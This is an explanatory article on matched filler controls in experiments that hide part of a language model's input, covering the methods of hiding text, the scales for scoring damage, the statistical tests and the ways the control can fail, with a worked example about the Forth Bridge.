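# Matched filler controls in experiments that hide part of a language model's input

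## What it means to hide part of a model's input

In a common kind of experiment on language models, researchers hide a passage of the input, run the model again, and take any fall in performance as a sign that the model was using the passage. Hiding text can disrupt a model whatever the text contained, so a matched filler control repeats the procedure on a passage of the same length that is irrelevant to the task. Without this control, researchers can't tell how much of the fall comes from the missing information.

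Ablation means removing or disabling part of a system to see what changes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write input ablation as $d(M(x), M(x \setminus \tilde{x}))$, where $M$ is the model, $x$ the full input, $\tilde{x}$ the removed part, and $d$ a measure of the difference between the two outputs. In their experiments, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from the end of a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model's most likely answer changed. The formula leaves open how to remove $\tilde{x}$ and which difference to measure.

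### An example with four passages

Suppose a researcher gives a language model a prompt containing four encyclopaedia passages, about a botanical garden, the Forth Bridge, a breed of sheep and glassmaking, followed by a question asking what year the Forth Bridge opened. Only the second passage contains the answer, 1890. She builds 200 prompts on this pattern, each with different subjects, and the model answers 180 correctly. When she hides the second passage in every prompt, the model answers 120 correctly, and she concludes that it had been using that passage.

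The model could also have answered from memory. Models pick up facts like the opening of the Forth Bridge in training, which would explain why this one still gets 120 right without the passage. So it is unclear whether the model used the passage or its memory when it had both.

She is testing whether the model uses the second passage, so that passage is the relevant chunk. The third passage, about sheep, could serve as a filler chunk because it is irrelevant to the question. The damage is the drop in performance from the intact prompts to the altered ones.

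Her design is standard. *ContextCite* (2024), a method for tracing a model's response back to the sources in its input, includes it as a baseline called "leave-one-out", which removes each source in turn and records how much less probable the response becomes. The chunk can also come from the "thoughts" that some models write before they answer, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) traces responses back to sentences in these thoughts.

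### Tokens, attention and positions

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each model family divides text differently. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) planted a sentence of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821" in long inputs and asked for the code. The four-digit number took up five tokens in two of the model families and three in two others. Because a passage's length in tokens depends on the model, matching two passages for length requires counting them in that model's tokens.

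A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a final vector at the last position, then multiplies that vector by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. To write a longer answer, the model adds a token to the sequence and repeats the computation.

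Information travels between tokens through attention. At each of the model's layers, every token scores the tokens before it, softmax turns those scores into shares, and the token takes in a blend of the others' contents in proportion to the shares. The share that goes to a piece of evidence with score $s^*$, among other tokens with scores $s_j$, is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}.$$

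If four earlier tokens have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first receives about 71% of the attention and the others just under 10% each. Later tokens "read" a passage only in the sense that they draw on it through attention. Because the layers are stacked, they can also read it indirectly. The tokens of the sheep passage may take in information from the bridge passage at one layer, and the question's tokens may get it from them at the next.

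Each token also has a position number, which the model uses to determine the tokens' order and distance from each other. If every passage in the example is 50 tokens long and the question is 15, the bridge passage occupies positions 51 to 100, the sheep passage 101 to 150, and the question 201 to 215.

### Four ways of hiding a passage

Researchers hide text in several ways and do not agree on which is best. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how the text is hidden, so a fair comparison needs the same method on both sides. The main options are shown below, applied to the bridge passage.

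| Method | Length | Positions | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 165 tokens | Everything after the passage moves up by 50 | Sound if whole sentences go, broken if single words go |
| Mask symbol, one per token | 215 tokens | Unchanged | Fifty symbols stand where the sentences stood |
| Neutral replacement text | 215 tokens | Unchanged | Sound, with new content |
| Attention masking | 215 tokens, of which later tokens can read 165 | Unchanged, with a jump from 50 to 101 | Sound on the page, with a hole for the later tokens |

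Deletion is the simplest method and leaves no trace of the passage, but it also affects the remaining text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids it because it changes token positions and requires retokenizing the text. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measure how much one speaker's words help a model predict another's. Deleting a speaker would change both the position and the internal representation of every later message that had drawn on that speaker. A fall in the score would then combine the speaker's direct contribution with these indirect effects.

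Replacing hidden words with mask symbols preserves the input's length and the positions of the remaining words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces each hidden word with a dedicated mask token at the level of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. A variant sets those vectors to zero, but a zero vector can itself add artificial information, as a black dot does in an image.

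A model may never have learned what to do with a symbol that replaces hidden text, such as a mask token. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If the mask token replaces the word, the model still gives an answer, but no training example taught it that answer, which depends largely on factors such as the random numbers used to start training. An input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and a model may behave erratically on it for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

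Replacing a passage with neutral text, called filler replacement here, avoids odd symbols. For example, the researcher replaces the bridge passage with 50 tokens about a railway timetable and leaves them visible to the model. Researchers have tried many kinds of neutral text, though often to lengthen an input rather than to replace part of it. Liu used random numbers, random words and one repeated sentence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used essays by the programmer Paul Graham and whitespace in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*.

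The weakness of replacing text is that the model reads the replacement too. A passage about a different bridge, with its own opening year, would show the model a wrong answer, and the damage would include the effect of that distraction. Hase and colleagues also tested a method in which a second model generates several likely replacements and the experimenter averages the first model's predictions over them, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

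Attention masking leaves the text in place but stops later tokens from attending to it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that masking sets the attention weights on the blocked chunk to zero and scales up the remaining weights until they sum to one. In the four-token example above, blocking the first token raises the weight on each of the other three from just under 10% to 33%, so they gain influence even though the tokens themselves haven't changed.

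Du and colleagues chose masking because it keeps the distances between tokens intact. They put the evidence first and the question last, with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between them, and then masked everything in between. The model could read only the evidence and the question, but they were as far apart as in a long prompt. Liu did the equivalent by deleting the tokens and advancing the position numbers by the number of tokens deleted, and confirmed on a Llama model that the two procedures match. For the question about the bridge, masking the second passage is therefore equivalent to giving the model a text that jumps from position 50 to position 101. This jump is a positional gap, which ordinary training text does not contain.

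How much a mask hides depends on which tokens it stops from attending to the hidden text. Liu hid the filler from every later token but kept the first tokens of the input visible. Early tokens often serve as attention sinks, which receive much attention whatever they contain, and removing them can disrupt the model. Goodall and colleagues blocked only the direct path from the message they were scoring to the speaker they were testing. They acknowledge that information from that speaker could still leak through other messages. The calculation in *Local Causal Attribution* has a similar limit, because it leaves out information that later tokens had already taken from the chunk.

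Some newer models also carry a running memory that attention masks do not apply to. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) compared masking a record with rerunning such a model without it. Masking left traces of the record in the memory. After the rerun, the model replied that the text did not provide the requested code.

The choice between deletion and masking can reverse a finding. Goodall and colleagues took 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises, and measured how much the premises helped a model predict the claim. Each premise alone supplied about 0.8 bits of information per token of the claim when they deleted the premises they wanted to exclude, and more than 6.5 bits when they masked them. The average synergy, the information that only the two premises together supply, was +0.32 bits with deletion and −0.09 with masking, so masking would have reversed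 the paper's claim of positive synergy. They attribute the discrepancy to position, since a masked premise still pushes the claim later in the sequence than it is in the shorter input without that premise. They still prefer masking for a conversation in which both runs have the same length, and I see no reason in their numbers to think either method is right for every case.

### Scoring the change

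Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. In the example, accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, so the damage is 30 percentage points.

The log-probability of the correct answer is a finer score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, measured in nats. If hiding the passage lowers the probability of "1890" from 0.80 to 0.20, the damage is $\ln(0.80/0.20)$, or 1.39 nats. (Goodall and colleagues use bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) When the answer has several tokens, Liu feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and adds up the log-probabilities. Models split the same answer into tokens differently, so he compares these losses only within a model.

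A related score takes the response that the model gave to the intact prompt, whether or not it was correct, and measures how far its log-probability drops when part of the prompt is hidden. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how this score is used to test methods that rank passages by importance. The test removes the top-ranked passages together and measures the drop.

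The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. Suppose 66 of the researcher's 200 answers go from right to wrong, 6 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong answer to another. That makes 76 flips, a rate of 38%, although accuracy falls by only 30 points.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that flips miss any change that leaves the favoured answer in place. If the probability of "yes" moves from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still yes and the flip rate records nothing. Measures of divergence compare the two sets of probabilities directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an original distribution $P$ to an altered one $Q$ is

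$$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P(k) \ln \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. For the move from 0.95 to 0.85 it comes to 0.051 nats. It has no upper limit and depends on the order of comparison: from 0.85 to 0.95 it is 0.070. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes both features by comparing each distribution with the average of the two and taking the mean of the results, here 0.014 nats. Neither divergence tells whether the model got better or worse, only that its output moved.

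### What the example leaves open

The researcher's 30-point drop fits her conclusion, but it would also fit a model that answered from memory and made more errors because the prompt was altered. If she deleted the passage, she moved the question 50 positions earlier. If she used mask symbols, she inserted 50 symbols that the model may not have been trained on. If she masked attention, she left a gap in the positions and shifted attention weight onto the remaining passages. The same would have happened if she had hidden the passage about sheep instead. Her experiment doesn't show whether the model would then have kept its 180 correct answers or dropped to 120 again.

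## Why the damage must be compared with hiding something irrelevant

The researcher with the Forth Bridge prompts needs a third condition, in which she hides only the sheep passage in the intact prompts, using the same method. If the model still gets 180 answers right, hiding 50 tokens does little harm in itself, and the 30-point drop came from something particular to the bridge passage. If it gets 120, hiding the sheep passage did as much harm, so the drop is no evidence that the model was using the bridge passage.

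### The subtraction and its assumptions

Let $S_0$ be the score on the intact prompts, $S_R$ the score with the relevant chunk hidden and $S_F$ the score with the filler chunk hidden. The two damages are

$$D_R = S_0 - S_R \quad\text{and}\quad D_F = S_0 - S_F.$$

The filler damage $D_F$ estimates the generic disruption, which is the harm that hiding any comparable passage would do. The specific effect is the rest of the damage from hiding the relevant chunk:

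$$D_R - D_F = (S_0 - S_R) - (S_0 - S_F) = S_F - S_R.$$

The intact score cancels out, so the specific effect is the gap between the two altered conditions. The researcher still needs the intact prompts to tell how large the generic disruption is and whether the model could do the task before anything was hidden. She also needs them if she measures damage with a divergence, which compares each altered output with the intact one, so the intact output doesn't cancel.

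The subtraction gives the right answer only under three assumptions. Suppose that hiding the relevant chunk costs the model $G_R$ through disruption and $E_R$ through lost information, and that hiding the filler chunk costs $G_F$ and $E_F$. Suppose also that losing information while disrupted costs more (or less) than the two losses separately, by an amount $I$. Then

$$D_R - D_F = E_R + (G_R - G_F) - E_F + I.$$

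The researcher wants to measure $E_R$. She can do so if three assumptions hold: the filler is irrelevant, so $E_F = 0$; both operations are equally disruptive, so $G_R = G_F$; and the two kinds of loss simply add, so $I = 0$. She can't tell from the three scores whether any of these assumptions holds. She has to make the first two plausible by choosing the filler carefully. Whether the third holds depends on the scale on which she measures the damage.

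### A worked example, on three scales

The numbers here are invented. The researcher writes 200 new prompts and runs all three conditions. The model answers 180 correctly when the prompts are intact (90%), 140 when she hides the filler chunk (70%) and 110 when she hides the relevant chunk (55%).

Without the filler condition, she would have attributed the whole drop of 35 percentage points to hiding the relevant chunk. Hiding the filler caused a drop of 20 points, so 20 of the 35 points are generic and the other 15 (43%) are specific to the relevant chunk.

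That share changes if she measures accuracy differently. She could use the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so they are 9 at 90% accuracy, 2.33 at 70% and 1.22 at 55%, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. She could also use the logarithm of accuracy itself, which treats a loss as a proportion of the earlier accuracy.

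| Scale | Damage, relevant chunk hidden | Damage, filler chunk hidden | Specific effect | Specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 35 | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Log-odds | 2.00 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 32% |
| Logarithm of accuracy | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 49% |

The share is lowest in log-odds because that scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A drop from 90% to 70% divides the odds by 3.9, while a drop from 70% to 55% divides them by 1.9.

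Each scale assumes something different about how the two losses combine. Percentage points are right if hiding a passage lowers accuracy by 20 points regardless of what else the model has lost. The logarithm of accuracy is right if the disruption makes the model miss a fixed fraction of the questions it would otherwise have got right, here two in nine. Log-odds are right if each loss weakens the model's preference for the right answer by a fixed amount, which changes few answers when the preference is strong and many when it is close to even.

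Within one experiment, the choice of scale can't turn a positive specific effect into a negative one, as long as the experimenter converts the overall accuracies, because 70% with the filler hidden is above 55% with the relevant chunk hidden on every scale. But the choice can change which of two models appears to rely more on the passage. Suppose a second model scores 98% on the intact prompts, 95% with the filler hidden and 85% with the relevant chunk hidden. Its specific effect is smaller than the first model's in percentage points (10 against 15) but larger in log-odds (1.21 against 0.65).

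Hiding the relevant chunk can appear to help or hurt, compared with hiding filler, depending on whether we average probabilities or log-probabilities over prompts. Suppose there are two prompts, and the right answer has a probability of 0.5 on both when we hide the filler. When we hide the relevant chunk instead, the probability is 0.99 on one prompt and 0.10 on the other. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.545, but the average log-probability falls from −0.69 to −1.16, because the logarithm gives more weight to the large drop on the second prompt.

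Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out a related ambiguity in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a study of how irrelevant text lowers a model's performance. They recorded both the probability of the right answer and its logit, the raw score that the model gives a token before softmax. The probability also depends on the other tokens' logits, so it can fall because a wrong answer has gained support, even if support for the right answer hasn't changed.

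The safest practice is to choose the scale before running the experiment and to publish all three scores so readers can convert them to another scale. On any scale, the specific share is a poor main result when the total damage is small, because it divides one small, noisy number by another.

### Hiding a passage changes several things at once

The phrase "the effect of not having the bridge passage" is too vague to have a definite value in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*, Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) use the term compound treatment for a treatment that people can carry out in many ways. For example, people might prevent obesity through diet, exercise or surgery, and the effect on their health depends on which method they use.

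In a companion paper, *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) write $Y(a, k)$ for the outcome if treatment $a$ is carried out by means $k$. An operation might have three versions, one for each surgeon at a hospital. If it makes no difference who operates, then $Y(a, k) = Y(a, k')$ for any two surgeons $k$ and $k'$, and it is safe to speak of the effect of the operation. VanderWeele and Hernán call this condition treatment variation irrelevance. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, two surgeons might have the same survival rate but different infection rates.

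For the bridge passage, $a$ is "the model lacks the passage", and $k$ might be deletion, mask symbols, neutral replacement text or attention masking. The condition doesn't hold in general. Goodall and colleagues got very different figures for the same premises depending on whether they deleted or masked the excluded text. Two methods could also produce the same accuracy but different log-probabilities.

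Yang and colleagues apply this argument to edits of prompts. Swapping a patient's gender in a medical question also changes particular words, the grammar around them and how common the resulting phrases are. Any of these could change the answer. They list three solutions from the literature on multiple versions: specify the edit so narrowly that only one version remains, show that the effect is stable across versions, or estimate an average over them. They use a form of the third, testing whether an edit has a larger effect than one that preserves the meaning. When they retested published findings against paraphrases of matched size, few of the apparent effects were clearly larger than those of the paraphrases.

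A matched filler control hides an irrelevant passage by the same method $k$ used to hide the relevant one. Both conditions therefore share the gap, the mask symbols or the shift in position, and differ in which passage is missing. Sham surgery follows the same reasoning. Patients in the comparison group get the anaesthetic and the incision without the repair, so doctors can separate the benefit of the repair from the effects of the rest of the procedure.

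The result still applies only to the method of hiding the researcher used. If she masks attention in both conditions, she has estimated the specific effect under attention masking. To make a broader claim, she would have to repeat the comparison with deletion or replacement and get a similar figure.

### What to match

The filler chunk should resemble the relevant chunk in everything that could affect the amount of disruption, starting with length, so that $G_R$ and $G_F$ are close. Yang and colleagues found that models changed their answers more often when a paraphrase altered a larger share of the tokens, and hiding a larger share probably has the same effect. Length must be measured in the tokens of the model under test, because token counts for the same text differ between models. The longest prompts in *MWE-ECL* (2026), a test of how models interpret ambiguous phrases, came to about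 137,000 tokens for a DeepSeek model and 154,000 for a Qwen model.

A passage's distance from the question also matters, because hiding a passage affects every later token that would have attended to it, and an early passage has more of these. In the Forth Bridge prompts, 115 tokens follow the bridge passage and 65 follow the sheep passage, so the sheep control disturbs fewer tokens and may understate the generic disruption. The botanical garden passage has 165 tokens after it, so the garden and sheep controls average 115, the same as the bridge passage. However, the garden passage contains the first tokens of the input, which may act as attention sinks. Putting a short instruction at the top of every prompt would keep the sinks outside all four passages. A simpler way to control for position is to shuffle the passages so that the relevant passage and the filler each appear in every position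 equally often.

Huang, Mallavarapu and Kalt (2026), in *Beyond Evidence Coverage*, show how a control matched on length can still differ in position. Their experiment restored access to blocked text instead of removing access. Each question needed two facts, such as a person's favourite city and the name of that city's mayor. They put the paragraphs in two blocks, with one of the facts in each, and stopped the second block's tokens from attending to the first block. The model could still read both blocks when it wrote its answer. They then let the second block's tokens attend to either the first block's supporting paragraph or the same number of tokens from paragraphs that did not support the answer.

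On 200 multi-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, opening the supporting paragraph raised three models' average F1 score by 7.6 points. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Opening the control text changed the score by −0.8 points, so the effect specific to the supporting paragraph was 8.4 points. But the supporting paragraph was always last in its block, right next to the second block, and the control text came before it, so the supporting paragraph's advantage could have come from being closer to the second block. In a further test on two of the models, the supporting paragraph was moved to the front of its block and the control text was taken from near the second block. The supporting paragraph still beat the control by 9.9 points on one model and 7.9 on the other, so closeness doesn't explain the result.

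A mismatch in sentence boundaries is easy to overlook and can distort the comparison. If the relevant chunk is a complete paragraph but the filler chunk starts in the middle of one sentence and ends in the middle of another, hiding the filler leaves two fragments. The input then has broken grammar only in the filler condition, so the estimate of generic disruption is too high. Matching the token count exactly often requires cutting sentences this way. It is probably better to hide whole sentences and accept a difference of a few tokens, or to collect extra filler passages and keep those whose length fits.

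Hiding one row of a table disrupts the input differently from hiding a sentence of prose, so filler in the same format as the relevant chunk, whether that is a heading, a bullet point or computer code, is usually the better match. But filler that closely resembles the relevant chunk can itself help the model. Kukreja and colleagues gave models the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit of "Berlin" changed when they put another sentence in front. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8, although it contains no information about Germany, because it works as an example of how to complete the sentence. A researcher who used that sentence as filler and hid it would remove something useful and count the loss as generic disruption.

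The last variable is the attention each chunk receives. Masking a chunk scales up all the other weights, and they grow more when the chunk's share is larger. Masking the bridge passage multiplies every other weight by 1.67 if it receives 40% of the attention, but masking the sheep passage multiplies them by only 1.05 if it receives 5%. These shifts may well affect the answer. Liu measured the attention from the question's final token to the planted code, using the attention heads (the units that compute attention within a layer) that focused on the code most. Depending on the model, the logarithm of this attention explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how badly the model did. Input length explained between 2% and 8%. Liu did not manipulate attention directly, so these figures show a correlation.

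Attention is harder to match than length, since a passage may receive a lot of attention because the model is using it. Filler that receives as much attention as the evidence will often resemble the evidence and may compete with it. A researcher with several filler passages can check whether hiding the ones that receive more attention does more damage. If so, she should treat the damage from hiding filler as a lower estimate of the generic disruption. Otherwise, the difference in attention between filler and evidence probably matters little.

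### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Two other comparisons also use filler, and papers sometimes offer one where the argument needs another.

| Control | What the researcher does | What she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filler control | Hides the sheep passage and leaves the bridge passage visible | How much damage comes from hiding any passage of that size |
| Filler replacement | Puts 50 tokens about a railway timetable where the bridge passage stood | How well the model does without the information when there is no hole in the text |
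| Visible filler control | Leaves the filler visible that another condition hides | Whether damage comes from the presence of the filler or from hiding it |

Replacing the bridge passage with timetable text as filler removes the information about the bridge, so it can't show what hiding does when that information is still there. It also needs its own control, in which the timetable text replaces the sheep passage. Without that control, the researcher can't tell whether the damage came from losing the bridge passage or from adding the timetable text.

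In the Forth Bridge design, the intact prompt already serves as the visible filler control, because the model can read the sheep passage in it. Researchers need a separate condition when they add filler to a short prompt and then hide it, as Du and colleagues did to study length. If the score is lower on the long, masked prompt than on the short one, the cause may be the greater distance between the evidence and the question, or the gap left by masking. Liu therefore ran a third version with the same filler left visible, which kept the input length and the position of the evidence fixed, and he argues that the masking did the harm in his task.

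Filler replacement can also help test the assumption that the two kinds of loss add. The matched filler control gives the effect of losing the information when the input is also disrupted, $S_F - S_R$. Filler replacement gives the effect of losing it when the input is undisturbed, $S_0 - S_P$, where $S_P$ is the score with the replacement text. If the losses add on a given scale, these two effects should be equal.

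In the invented example, losing the information lowered accuracy by 15 points when the input was already disrupted. A fourth condition could replace the information with filler in an otherwise intact input. Accuracy should then fall from 90% to 75% if the losses add in percentage points, to 82.5% if they add in log-odds, and to 70.7% if they add in the logarithm of accuracy. The result would show which of the corresponding shares, 43%, 32% or 49%, deserves the most trust. This check requires replacement text that neither helps nor distracts the model, and telling 75% from 70.7% would take a fairly large experiment.

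### Testing the difference between the damages

Each prompt in the example contains three irrelevant passages, and the researcher should use more than one of them as a control. If she uses only one per prompt, an unlucky choice can distort the result, and she can't tell how much the choice mattered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals include variation between questions but not between choices of control text.

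Experiments that disable parts of a model, rather than hide parts of its input, offer useful examples of matched controls. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), researchers disabled one component of a small Gemma model and compared the result with the average of three random sets of the same size. The targeted damage cut response length from 27.4 to 1.0. The random damage gave an average of 36.3 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so the targeted result was far outside the range of the controls. The random damage also made responses longer than the intact model's, which the researchers would have missed if they had compared the targeted damage only with the intact model.

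*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the attention heads that scored above 85% on a test of whether they carried information about the context. For comparison, it disabled an equal number of heads chosen at random from those that scored 55% or below, with a new draw for each of 32 samples. Heads with scores in between were in neither group. When an experiment hides text, passages that might be slightly relevant, such as one on another Scottish bridge, should also be in neither group.

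For prompt $i$ with $m$ filler chunks, the quantity to analyse is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_i(F_j) - s_i(R),$$

where $s_i(F_j)$ is the score with filler chunk $j$ hidden and $s_i(R)$ the score with the relevant chunk hidden. The score can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it can be a log-probability. The mean of $\delta_i$ over all prompts is the specific effect. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the $\delta_i$ divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Extra filler chunks make each $\delta_i$ more precise but do not add prompts, so 200 prompts with three controls each still count as 200 observations. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which tests an internal feature of a model linked to empathy, researchers followed this order in one of their checks: they averaged five responses under random ablation for each prompt before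 comparing prompts in pairs.

Comparing the two altered conditions within each prompt removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. In an invented example with 200 prompts and one filler chunk per prompt, suppose the model gets 100 prompts right in both conditions, 40 right only when the filler is hidden, 10 right only when the relevant chunk is hidden, and 50 wrong in both. The effect specific to hiding the relevant chunk is (40 − 10)/200, or 15 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22 points. Treating the conditions as two unrelated sets of prompts would raise the standard error to 4.8 points and widen the interval to about 6 to 24.

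When there is no simple formula for the standard error, a bootstrap can estimate it. The researcher draws 200 prompts at random from her 200, with repeats allowed, computes the specific effect on that set, and does this thousands of times to see how much the effect varies. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 such sets. Each draw must use the same prompts for both conditions, as Yang and colleagues do, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

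When a prompt contains many filler passages, we can also check the result on that prompt alone by ranking all the passages by how much damage hiding each one does. Suppose the prompt contains 19 irrelevant passages and one relevant one, and hiding the relevant one does the most damage. If the relevant passage were no different from the rest, this would happen only one time in 20.

A common mistake is to test each damage against zero and compare which results are significant. Suppose that hiding the relevant chunk lowers the score by 10 points and hiding the filler lowers it by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The first drop is statistically significant ($p = 0.01$) and the second is not ($p = 0.13$). These two tests do not show that only hiding the relevant chunk hurt the model, because the specific effect is the 4-point difference between the drops. If the standard error of that difference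 is also 4, then $p = 0.32$, and there is no clear evidence of a specific effect.

With 200 prompts, the damages of 35 and 20 points in the worked example would both be clearly different from zero. Someone who checked only whether each damage differed from zero might then make the opposite mistake and conclude that the passages mattered equally.

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals to count how often neuroscientists compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. The error was possible in 157 articles, of which 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 made the error at least once. Most of the errors came from comparing an experimental group with a control group, such as one given a placebo or sham brain stimulation. Comparing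 a relevant chunk with filler has the same structure. In a further 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, they found no correct tests and at least 25 errors.

They were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the cases with errors, and some papers' main claims did not depend on that test, so they did not conclude that all these papers were wrong. They also warn that when the same subjects appear in both conditions, ordinary error bars can't show whether the two conditions differ, because they ignore the correlation between a subject's two scores. A chart of the specific effect should therefore show the error bar of the difference rather than separate error bars for the two damages.

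A test that finds no difference between two conditions does not show that they are equal. Huang and colleagues make this point about intervals that contain zero, and Yang and colleagues read such a result as "indistinguishable from the reference". Intervals of −1 to 1 point and −15 to 20 points would both appear in a table as "not significant", but only the first rules out a large specific effect.

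### Where the control fails

A matched filler control can miss real use of a passage when the same information is available elsewhere in the input. Suppose the glassmaking passage also mentions that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. When the researcher hides the bridge passage, the model gets the year from the glassmaking passage. Accuracy stays at 90%, the same as when she hides the sheep passage, so the specific effect is zero even though the model may have been using the bridge passage whenever it was visible. To detect that use, she has to hide both passages that contain the year and compare the result with hiding two that don't. Better filler alone would not help, because the year would still be visible in the glassmaking passage.

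The model's memory can also substitute for a passage. Huang and colleagues tested each model with no paragraphs (closed-book) and with only one of the two supporting paragraphs, then repeated their analysis on the questions where the model scored below half marks in all of these tests. On these questions, the average advantage of the supporting paragraph over the control text remained positive for every model in both question sets, but two of the intervals for the main comparisons included zero. Screening like this makes the results easier to interpret, but they then apply only to questions that the model can't answer in other ways.

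Models may also be able to reconstruct missing text from what surrounds it. If a model can fill in a hidden sentence from the next one, hiding that sentence will do little damage even if the model normally relies on it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted inputs and includes an experiment that tests whether this recovery depends on particular attention heads.

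Filler that looks irrelevant may still affect the answer. Useful filler, such as the sentence about Paris, makes the filler damage too large and the specific effect too small. Distracting filler does the opposite, because hiding it helps the model. Kukreja and colleagues found that "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and that a longer sentence on computers performing mathematical simulations lowered it by 2.3. The benefit of hiding a sentence like that could offset some of the disruption caused by hiding it, so the researcher would measure too little filler damage and attribute too much to the relevant chunk.

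When Kukreja and colleagues used whole paragraphs as irrelevant text, they removed any that overlapped with the subject or the answer in wording or meaning. This excludes accidental clues, but the remaining paragraphs can still distract the model. Before the main experiment, the researcher can test for both problems by deleting the filler from her prompts and checking whether accuracy rises or falls, though deletion has side effects too.

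Irrelevant filler is hardest to find inside a model's own reasoning, because later steps often use earlier ones, unlike the independent passages in an encyclopaedia prompt. The model might recall the formula for the area of a circle in one sentence and apply it ten sentences later. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, blocked attention to earlier parts of mathematical solutions and found that the model's internal state at the start of a step depended on the reasoning before it. A block of reasoning picked at random may therefore contain something that the answer needs. Using it as filler will tend to overstate the damage caused by hiding any text at all. This makes a result more convincing if hiding the target text still does more damage than hiding the filler, and less convincing if there is no difference.

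Chance performance also limits how large the specific effect can be. In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives a score of 25%. Suppose that a model gets 60% on the intact prompts, 30% with the filler hidden and 25% with the relevant chunk hidden. The specific effect is 5 points, but it could hardly have been larger, because hiding the filler had already brought the model close to guessing.

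The same problem occurs at the top of the scale. In one of Yang and colleagues' medical tasks, a model gave the same answer to 99 of 100 questions. In simulations based on that case, two measures calculated from the final answers failed to detect effects of any size, but measures based on the probabilities detected them. Log-probabilities also help at the bottom of the scale, since the right answer can keep losing probability after accuracy has fallen to chance.

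Finer scores do not remove every threshold. On one of Liu's models, the loss stayed close to zero until the attention on the evidence had fallen to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Hiding filler might therefore bring a model closer to the threshold without visible damage, while hiding the relevant chunk might take it past the threshold. The generic disruption would then look like zero even though it had contributed to the failure. If hiding filler already takes the model past the threshold, the effect of losing the relevant content can be underestimated instead. Before running the full experiment, the researcher can hide filler chunks of several lengths in a few dozen prompts and choose a length at which the model loses some accuracy but remains well above guessing.

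## How much damage comes from hiding text that does not matter

Hiding irrelevant text sometimes barely affects a model's predictions and sometimes ruins them. The damage depends on the model, how the text is hidden and which tokens are hidden, so the researcher with the Forth Bridge prompts can't take a figure for it from someone else's experiment.

Comparisons of this kind began in feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. In 2017 Samek and colleagues proposed testing these scores by masking the high-scoring tokens, which should lower performance more than masking random tokens if the high-scoring tokens matter. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, call this test the erasure metric.

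Random removal holds the amount and the method constant, as a matched filler control does, but it can also hide relevant tokens. If the researcher masks 50 of the 200 passage tokens at random, she hides 12 or 13 tokens of the bridge passage on average, perhaps including the year. The measured damage then includes the effect of losing that information, so it tends to overstate the disruption from hiding text in general. Random masking also leaves small gaps throughout the prompt instead of the one large gap left by hiding the irrelevant sheep passage.

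### Early results from image models

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these copies scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels held enough information for that score, so about 63 of the 76 points the original model lost need not have come from missing information. In their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they retrain the classifier in this way before they evaluate any importance score.

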